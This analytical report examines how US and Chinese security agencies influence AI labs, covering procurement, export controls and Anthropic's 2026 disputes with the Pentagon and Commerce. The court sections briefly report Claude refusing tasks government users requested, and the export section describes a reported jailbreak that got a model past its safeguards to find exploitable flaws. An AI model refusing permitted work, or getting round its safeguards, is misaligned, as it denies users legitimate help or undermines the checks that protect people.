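### When agencies did set the direction

Security agencies set the direction of computing research in the 1960s and 1970s. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), opened a computing office in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist. He wanted people to work with computers interactively, at a time when most users handed in a stack of punched cards and waited hours for the result. Few companies would pay for such research, so Licklider funded university groups, most famously at MIT. ARPA became the main funder of American AI research, and in 1969 it connected the first sites of ARPANET, the forerunner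 of the internet.

ARPA's speech programme is a clear example of a government driving research. In 1971 the agency set a five-year target for systems that could understand connected speech using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, with an error rate below 10%. It then paid several groups to compete. Carnegie Mellon's system, Harpy, met the target in 1976 with 1,011 words. ARPA nevertheless declined to fund a second five-year programme, and many of the researchers, who had taken up the problem because of ARPA's money, stopped working on it.

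DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan's computing plans, and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. It directed the research toward military goals such as a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots.

Far smaller sums than $200 million have sometimes changed the direction of a technology. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross a desert course, and no vehicle finished. It doubled the prize the next year, and five finished. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team from Stanford, went on to start Google's self-driving car project. But $200 million is too little to redirect a lab that other customers pay billions of dollars a quarter. An agency would get more for its money in areas with few commercial buyers, such as analysing sonar recordings.

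### Whether a government could secretly have a better model

An agency that can't redirect the labs might still run its own programme in secret. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that AI is splitting permanently into a commercial branch and a classified one, with different data and with capabilities that outsiders cannot measure. He bases this on how governments have taken control of other technologies with military uses. That history is a reason to expect classified AI work, but it isn't evidence that the work is ahead of the commercial labs.

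The best precedents for a secret lead come from cryptography. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ worked out that they might not need to. Three years later his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, now known as public-key cryptography. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the original primes. Recovering those from a large enough product was far beyond any computer of the time. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method at MIT in 1977. GCHQ didn't reveal its work until 1997.

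The NSA had a similar lead in differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by feeding it many pairs of messages with chosen differences. Patterns in how the outputs differ reveal information about the key. IBM researchers discovered the technique in 1974 while designing what became the US encryption standard. The NSA already knew about it and asked them to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

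These cases show that an agency can be years ahead of university researchers and keep it secret for decades, so the lack of a leak today proves little. However, the discoveries needed only a few clever mathematicians and modest computers. GCHQ also made little use of its idea, and the academic version came to protect online shopping. IBM's researchers found differential cryptanalysis independently, so the NSA's lead over the best private team was shorter than its lead over the public.

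A secret lead in general-purpose AI would be much more expensive. Congress gave all US intelligence programmes, civilian and military, about $106 billion in fiscal year 2024. The NSA's share is secret, but a budget that Edward Snowden leaked put it at $10.8 billion in 2013. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply that it spent about $17.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $70 billion a year at that rate. Much of this pays for serving customers, which a secret programme could mostly avoid. But if even a third went on developing models, that would be about $23 billion a year, more than twice the NSA's 2013 budget. GCHQ has less money, since it shares a few billion pounds a year with MI5 and MI6.

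The best reply to this calculation is that training one model costs far less than running a company. Grogan cites estimates of about $500 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a reported cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek-R1. The NSA could hide either sum, and it could also start from a downloaded model and train it further on intercepted messages that no company has.

That would be a good way to build a useful classified model, but not to overtake the labs. The cost of a final training run doesn't include the failed experiments that researchers learned from when designing it, and DeepSeek excluded such costs from the figure it published for the model underlying R1. A secret team could avoid many of those costs by copying published work, but to overtake the labs it would also have to make discoveries that their much larger research staffs had missed.

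The team would also need chips and electricity. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip in 2024, uses roughly 150 megawatts, while the NSA's large data centre in Utah was built to use 65. An agency could hide its chips inside commercial data centres, some of whose owners already run classified services for the government. But those owners would then know about the programme, and several invest in the labs or compete with them.

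Hiring would be harder still. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. Contractors can pay more than the government, and some people would accept a lower salary to serve their country. But if several hundred top researchers disappeared from public work, their colleagues would notice.

Agencies also don't behave as though they had something better. NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told the August conference that the agency had used AI for decades, but that the newer systems' abilities were a "transformative change". Defense One linked those improvements to the NSA's more aggressive effort to obtain models. A small group inside the NSA may have a better model and hide it from the rest of the agency, but a model that so few people can use would be much less useful to the agency.

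The request to pause encryption research, reported in December 2026, is harder to interpret. According to VandeHei, the labs told the government that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power, which "spooked the NSA". *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a milder account from Reuters, in which the agency was considering limits.

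If the labs' progress surprised the NSA, its own AI probably wasn't ahead in this area. But the agency could also have reacted as it did because it already knew of the weaknesses the labs had found and feared that China would learn of them. In 1974 it asked IBM to keep a discovery quiet because it already knew how valuable the discovery was. Outsiders would have trouble telling surprise from prior knowledge. Even prior knowledge would show only that the NSA was ahead in codebreaking, where it has decades of experience and many specialists, not that it had a better general-purpose model.

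VandeHei also wrote that the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models resembles "a secret regulatory regime". Secret regulation is much more plausible than a secret frontier model, because it requires only some testers, a few cooperative companies and occasional phone calls. Classified versions of the labs' models are even more likely, given the agreements the Pentagon has already announced. The agencies may also have specialised systems that outperform anything public at breaking codes or analysing intercepted signals.

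The chance that a government has a secret general-purpose model ahead of the labs' models is perhaps a few per cent at most. Any of these would be evidence of one: large chip orders with no known buyer, a group of leading researchers dropping out of sight, or the NSA no longer asking the labs for access.

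## China's security agencies and its AI companies

### Fusion policy and the duty to help

China publishes far less than the United States about how its security agencies deal with AI companies, so foreign commentators often rely on official policy and assume that every Chinese company does what the policy describes.

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims mainly to have the People's Liberation Army (PLA) draw on civilian technology, with private firms competing for contracts that used to go to state-owned companies. Deng Xiaoping started in 1978 by encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence plans. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that the reforms have had mixed success and that Beijing now uses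 the term less in public, though its goals haven't changed. The policy makes military work easier to win and more rewarding, but it doesn't oblige AI labs to do any.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for such help. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days in detention, or a criminal charge in serious cases. American agencies can also demand data from companies, but the companies can challenge the demands in court. Yahoo did so in a secret court in 2008 and lost, and the public eventually learned about the case. A Chinese company has no independent court to turn to, and the law requires it to keep secret what it knows about intelligence work.

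The Ministry of State Security can therefore almost certainly get DeepSeek's user records if it wants them. But the law covers help with intelligence work, and it does not explicitly allow an agency to order a company to train a particular model. The law is good evidence that Chinese agencies can watch the labs, but much weaker evidence that they decide what the labs build.

### Who wins the army's AI contracts

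The best public evidence of actual dealings comes from the PLA's purchasing notices. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024 that named the winners of AI-related contracts. They used keyword searches and an OpenAI model to identify relevant notices, and a person decided whenever the two disagreed. 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked up the owners of the 338 that had won two or more, counting subsidiaries as part of their parent companies.

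State-owned companies won the most money. Their contracts had a disclosed value of $242.9 million, about 63% of the total for the 338 suppliers, and averaged almost $750,000 each. The largest winner among them was China Electronics Technology Group, a maker of military radars and drones, with 90 contracts.

Of the 338 suppliers, 243 were companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, but these contracts averaged only $170,000. They won 61% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, almost the same share as state-owned companies, though each notice lists at most three bidders. Only one of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20 or more contracts, including one for speech processing and translation.

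Having no reported state ownership is a weak test of whether a company is private. Sichuan Tengden, which sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, passes it even though its founder came from a state aircraft design institute and two regional governments have invested in the company.

Research institutions won 423 contracts. Almost half went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close military ties. Civilian universities also won some, including Shanghai Jiao Tong with 15 and Tsinghua with seven. One of Tsinghua's was for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Z.ai, one of China's leading labs, grew out of a Tsinghua research group. The US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military. The company disputed this.

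None of the suppliers that McFaul and colleagues discuss is a leading developer of general-purpose models. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total only $535.5 million over two years, less than the $800 million ceiling on the four contracts that the Pentagon awarded to American labs in July 2025. Contracts of this size could keep a small drone company in business but are too small to change Alibaba's direction.

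However, the notices leave out the purchases that matter most, including classified contracts and work that the PLA awards by invitation, which can follow from winning a public tender. A contract for a lab to train a model for Chinese intelligence would probably be missing. The dataset also lacks a set of contracts from early 2023, and its definition of AI-related work is broad enough to include drones and virtual reality. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. These show what the army wants, including tools to support commanders' decisions and to combine data from different sensors, but not whether anyone built them.

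### DeepSeek in military tenders

An award notice also doesn't have to reveal whose model a contractor uses. Some tenders specify one, and Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of tenders over six months of 2025 for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of these contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computing hardware built mainly on Huawei chips.

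This is good evidence that the PLA wants to use DeepSeek, but weak evidence that DeepSeek works for the PLA, because a contractor can adapt one of DeepSeek's open models without the company's permission. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, and few people concluded that Meta was working for the PLA.

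Claims that Chinese AI companies directly help the country's military and intelligence agencies come from American officials. In June 2025 an unnamed senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. That November, the Financial Times reported a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping the Chinese military target the United States, which Alibaba denied. The officials may have had good intelligence, but they did not publish it, and they were arguing for tougher policies towards China. DeepSeek has more likely than not given the army some technical help, because doing so would take little effort and refusing would be risky, but such help would not mean that the army chooses the company's research.

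PLA researchers disagree about how useful the models are. Some praise their low computing needs, while others report delays and overly aggressive choices of target. Some of this research is shaky. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary, experts at an army academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones and prefer V3 as more compact, but both models have 671 billion parameters. Police mostly use the models for routine tasks such as drafting documents.

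### State money, travel permits and release rules

DeepSeek refused outside investment for years. In June 2026 it closed a funding round of more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to two unnamed sources cited by The Information. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that all investors except a state-backed AI fund had to invest through a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and got no votes. The state-backed fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. A month before the round closed, Fortune (2026) had named the state's chip fund as the lead investor.

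The state's votes give it a formal say in the company but not control. Liang reportedly supplied about 20 billion yuan of the money himself. At a valuation of about $50 billion, all the other investors together would have bought roughly 9% of the company, and Liang already owned nearly all the rest. DeepSeek built its best-known models before the investment. The state fund's investment would matter more if it came with something the company couldn't get elsewhere, such as scarce chips.

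The government has also begun to restrict researchers' travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. It cited unnamed sources, and Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. In September, Bloomberg's sources said some executives' spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips abroad, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). It was unclear whether this applied to the families of all restricted staff.

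The evidence for the legal basis is firmer. Rules in force since 15 September let the authorities impose exit bans on citizens who violate technology export regulations or endanger "industrial or technological security". *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, as saying that outsiders would learn how China applies the rules only from actual cases. Travel limits make it harder for researchers to emigrate or share what they know. They also give officials a list of the important people at each lab and a way to punish them.

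China's rules on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. The tests put heavy weight on political content, and as a result Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. This censorship is the clearest public case of the Chinese government changing what labs build, though the Cyberspace Administration is a regulator and censor rather than a security agency.

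Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues in its title that China could use its existing system for controlling model releases on dangerous models too. So far the system doesn't seem to screen for hacking ability, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 despite its weak safeguards against cyberattacks.

China may start restricting foreign access to its AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July, from unnamed sources, that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting such access. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would apply to transferring a model abroad but not to letting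 foreigners use it through a website or app. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another lab, MiniMax, had already registered to release models openly and license them overseas. If registration becomes compulsory, officials will be able to block an open release by refusing to register it.

The government has also intervened after companies have acted. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that Beijing forced Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company. It also cites a report that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. If security agencies closely supervised these labs, officials would presumably have known already whether this had happened.

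### How American chip controls shape Chinese labs

The US government may have changed Chinese labs' technical work more than China's security agencies have. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow its military modernisation. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

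DeepSeek's V3 model shows how export rules can affect engineering. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the 2022 American rules. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the standard version, which can slow training because the model is split across many chips that must constantly share results. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage this traffic, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while they waited for data. American policy therefore pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency, though a company with a limited budget would have wanted some of these savings anyway.

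Chinese labs could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department announced a rule restricting this on 16 November 2026. *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that the rule covers overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who doubted that the department's export bureau had written the rule. If the fellow is right, another part of the government wrote it, though not necessarily a security agency.

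The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot reacted within days by dropping plans to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The account appears to rest on unnamed sources. If it is right, Moonshot gave up computing power it was about to pay for because of a government rule, which is good evidence that the state is driving the company's decisions.

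Despite the controls, restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Together they use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, roughly as much as a million H100s, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises data from the chip research firm of that name. The firm expects labs to train models inside China and run them for customers from data centres abroad. The controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to prefer domestic chips. A Reuters review of tenders and patents, carried by BusinessWorld, found demand for Huawei's AI chips among PLA-affiliated organisations, although Reuters could not confirm one analyst's claim that the PLA was turning to suppliers that use only Chinese hardware.

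### How Chinese scholars and officials describe the risks

Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) argues that the Trump administration is still promoting innovation but also wants to see more of what frontier models can do and to control who gets them. The paper predicts that allies that accept American security requirements will get the best models while other countries lose access. It cites the American export order on Anthropic's models as a sign of this escalation.

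On military risk, the Fudan analysis largely agrees with many American researchers. Commanders may trust a model's output too much and mistake a minor clash for the start of an attack, and rival armies have no established way to warn each other about AI accidents. The paper adds that when one country speeds up its military use of AI, others feel pressure to do the same. These arguments apply equally to the PLA, but scholars at a Chinese state university have much less freedom to criticise it.

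In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for encouraging open source, but also for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the leadership hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and security, and points out that labs have kept releasing open models despite years of predictions that the government would stop them. Worries about American models such as Mythos have made Beijing more protective of its own, according to The Straits Times, and American officials give much the same reason for guarding theirs.

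### Which channels are stronger in each country

| Channel | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Weaker: private investors and customers pay for the labs | Stronger: a state fund has votes in DeepSeek |
| Buying | Stronger on the public record: agencies buy directly from the labs | Contractors adapt open models, and direct sales are mostly invisible |
| Testing before release | Voluntary, and aimed at dangers such as hacking | Compulsory for public chatbots, and aimed largely at political content |
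| Restricting | Export orders and informal requests, which companies can contest | Export rules and blocked sales, which companies rarely contest |
| Staff | Former officials join labs, and lab engineers work inside agencies | Leading researchers reportedly need permission to travel |
| Secret parallel work | Probably nothing ahead of the labs | Unknown, though a shortage of chips makes a secret lead unlikely |

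The Chinese government almost certainly has more power over its labs than the American government has over American ones, given China's published laws and lack of independent courts. It is much less clear whether Chinese security agencies use this power to choose what the labs build. The labs' most visible products are general-purpose models that they sell cheaply or give away, as companies competing for customers would. An agency that controlled the labs would probably have stopped the open releases, since anyone can use those models, including American intelligence.

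Outsiders should be less confident in any claim about how China's security agencies deal with its AI companies, whether reassuring or alarming. Anthropic could quarrel publicly with the Pentagon, sue it and stay in business. A Chinese lab that received the same demands would probably give in or negotiate quietly, and the public might never hear of it.

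## Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a security agency can make a lab accept its terms of use. Anthropic refused the terms in public and then sued, so a court published much of a negotiation that would normally have stayed private. A few months later, two of the company's models went offline because of a letter from the Commerce Department, which tested whether the government can take a released model away from its users.

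### What Anthropic refused

Most of the known facts about the dispute come from Judge Rita Lin's ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

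These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model or block a request. If an officer had broken the terms, the company would have had to find out some other way and then complain or sue.

During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision and that surveillance law predates AI. An agency may lawfully hold many scattered records about a person, but a model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people.

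The Pentagon's case was that elected officials should decide how the military fights. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, so the demand did not single out Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argued that a company can decline military business but can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception, but a commander under attack can't wait for a software supplier to answer.

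Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether the law was a sufficient limit on the use of Claude. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not have ruled them out. The Pentagon thought that if Congress wanted a stricter rule, it should change the law. Anthropic thought it knew better than Congress what its model could safely do.

### From ultimatum to designation

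When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

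Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no business working with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have made Amazon choose between the military and Anthropic, both large customers of its cloud services.

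The paperwork came afterwards, with Michael's four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth's formal designation signed on 3 March. In the assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

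More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract.

### How rival labs and their staff responded

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). As Sam Altman described them, the terms banned domestic mass surveillance and sound close to what Anthropic had wanted. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

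Outsiders would need to compare both companies' full terms to know who was right. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI the same protections it had denied Anthropic, its real objection was to the company. If OpenAI accepted weaker wording, the Pentagon got what it had asked for from a more willing supplier.

Employees of rival labs OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both companies kept selling to the Pentagon, so the military still had access to frontier AI, though it lost a good model when Anthropic refused.

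### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, which Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) treats as separate authorities. Challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on suppliers to national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
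| Other measures reviewed | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | None |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a sensitive system. Lin ruled that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found the main technical fear unfounded, because Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each replacement before using it. The government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide flaws in a future version.

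Lin pointed out that any AI company could do that. The only difference was that the government did not trust Anthropic, which she traced largely to the company's public criticism. She therefore found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for exercising free speech. She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that nothing in the record showed the Pentagon had seriously considered milder measures. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

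Lin called the measures "illegal and baseless". Her ruling limits how the government can punish a supplier, but it does not give Anthropic a right to sell to the military. The Pentagon remains "free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and can end its contracts lawfully. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his presidential powers.

The D.C. Circuit had been more deferential from the start. In April its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. The court then upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

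Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarises the majority's reasons. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, rather than because the company supported regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

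Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and the Clearinghouse's summary indicates that she disagreed about how the 2018 Act defines a supply-chain risk. The Act covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while Section 3252 requires "an adversary", so a court applying the Act can find a risk without first deciding that the supplier is hostile.

The two courts also weighed similar facts differently. Lin discussed one case of Claude refusing government work, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. She also found that an Anthropic executive had raised a question about Claude's use in the military operation but that the company had done nothing to stop it. The appeals court saw refusals and disputes of this kind as evidence that the military couldn't fully rely on the product.

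The majority's concern about reliability was reasonable, but the same reasoning would let the Pentagon exclude almost any leading lab. At the hearing in May, Katsas said of the model, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The other leading labs also train their models to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully predict what any of these models will do. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's records pointed to a different kind of threat.

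The two rulings do not conflict. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems, but prevent the government from enforcing Trump's ban in civilian agencies or punishing contractors for unrelated business with Anthropic.

Neither ruling is necessarily final. ABC News reported that the government would probably fight Lin's decision. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear its case, arguing that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects them to agree, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. They had not decided when he wrote on 20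 November.

### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June. It also offered vetted organisations Mythos 5, a version with some of the safeguards against hacking removed. On 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

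Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The department cited its powers over emerging technologies and the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

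The law firm considered it unprecedented for Commerce to treat an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or to treat using the model over the internet as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely was not an export if the software itself stayed where it was. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the order ended before the case could settle the question.

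The letter gave no details of the security problem. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to get around the model's safeguards. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* traces the concern to a report from Amazon, whose researchers said they had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find exploitable software flaws.

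Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the examples it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others before the release. It argued that no lab can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

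Officials could reasonably have feared that a minor bypass found so soon after release would lead to a serious one. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to call the problem minor, and most of the public technical account comes from the company. It later trained a filter that it says blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter suggests that there was something to fix, but that Anthropic could have fixed it without withdrawing both models.

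The order also hurt the government's own defenders, since parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. On 26 June, Commerce let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable stayed offline.

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

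OpenAI limited a release without being ordered to. On 26 June it said it would initially offer three GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request, though Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." The limits lasted until July. The request was formally optional, but Commerce had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier.

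Foreign customers noticed the same power. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

### Security, retaliation or bargaining

The government described both actions as security decisions, but this explains the Pentagon dispute poorly. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national defence, and Michael was still trying to sign a contract with the company after declaring it an unacceptable threat. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, so Lin may have overstated the contradiction between the two threats. But the government also told her court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said.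 If officials believed this, new terms would not have reassured them, yet Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic sign them.

Security explains the June order much better. Officials acted after a specific technical report, restored defenders' access first, and lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards. They also asked OpenAI to limit its release. The hardest fact to explain is that the US government had helped test Fable before launch and let the release go ahead. A ban on foreign users also would not have stopped an American criminal from using the bypass. But export law is mainly about foreigners, and officials may have used the fastest legal tool they had.

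Political retaliation fits the Pentagon dispute well. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and the government punished the company the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's new terms. But the Pentagon had demanded those terms months before the quarrel became public, and Hegseth's rule applied to every AI supplier. Retaliation is a poor explanation for the June order, which deprived the NSA of a tool it wanted and ended after 18 days. By then White House officials had been discussing ways to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

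The bargaining explanation is that officials used threats to get better terms. Hegseth's deadline, his two alternative threats and Michael's later emails all fit this explanation, as does the June settlement, in which Anthropic promised to cooperate on models it had not yet built. But a negotiator who wanted Anthropic to sign would have had little reason to let the president announce a permanent ban before the deadline had passed. Civilian agencies with no part in the negotiation also cut Anthropic off. In the June dispute, there is no public sign that officials asked for anything before sending the letter, so bargaining may explain the end of that dispute better than its start.

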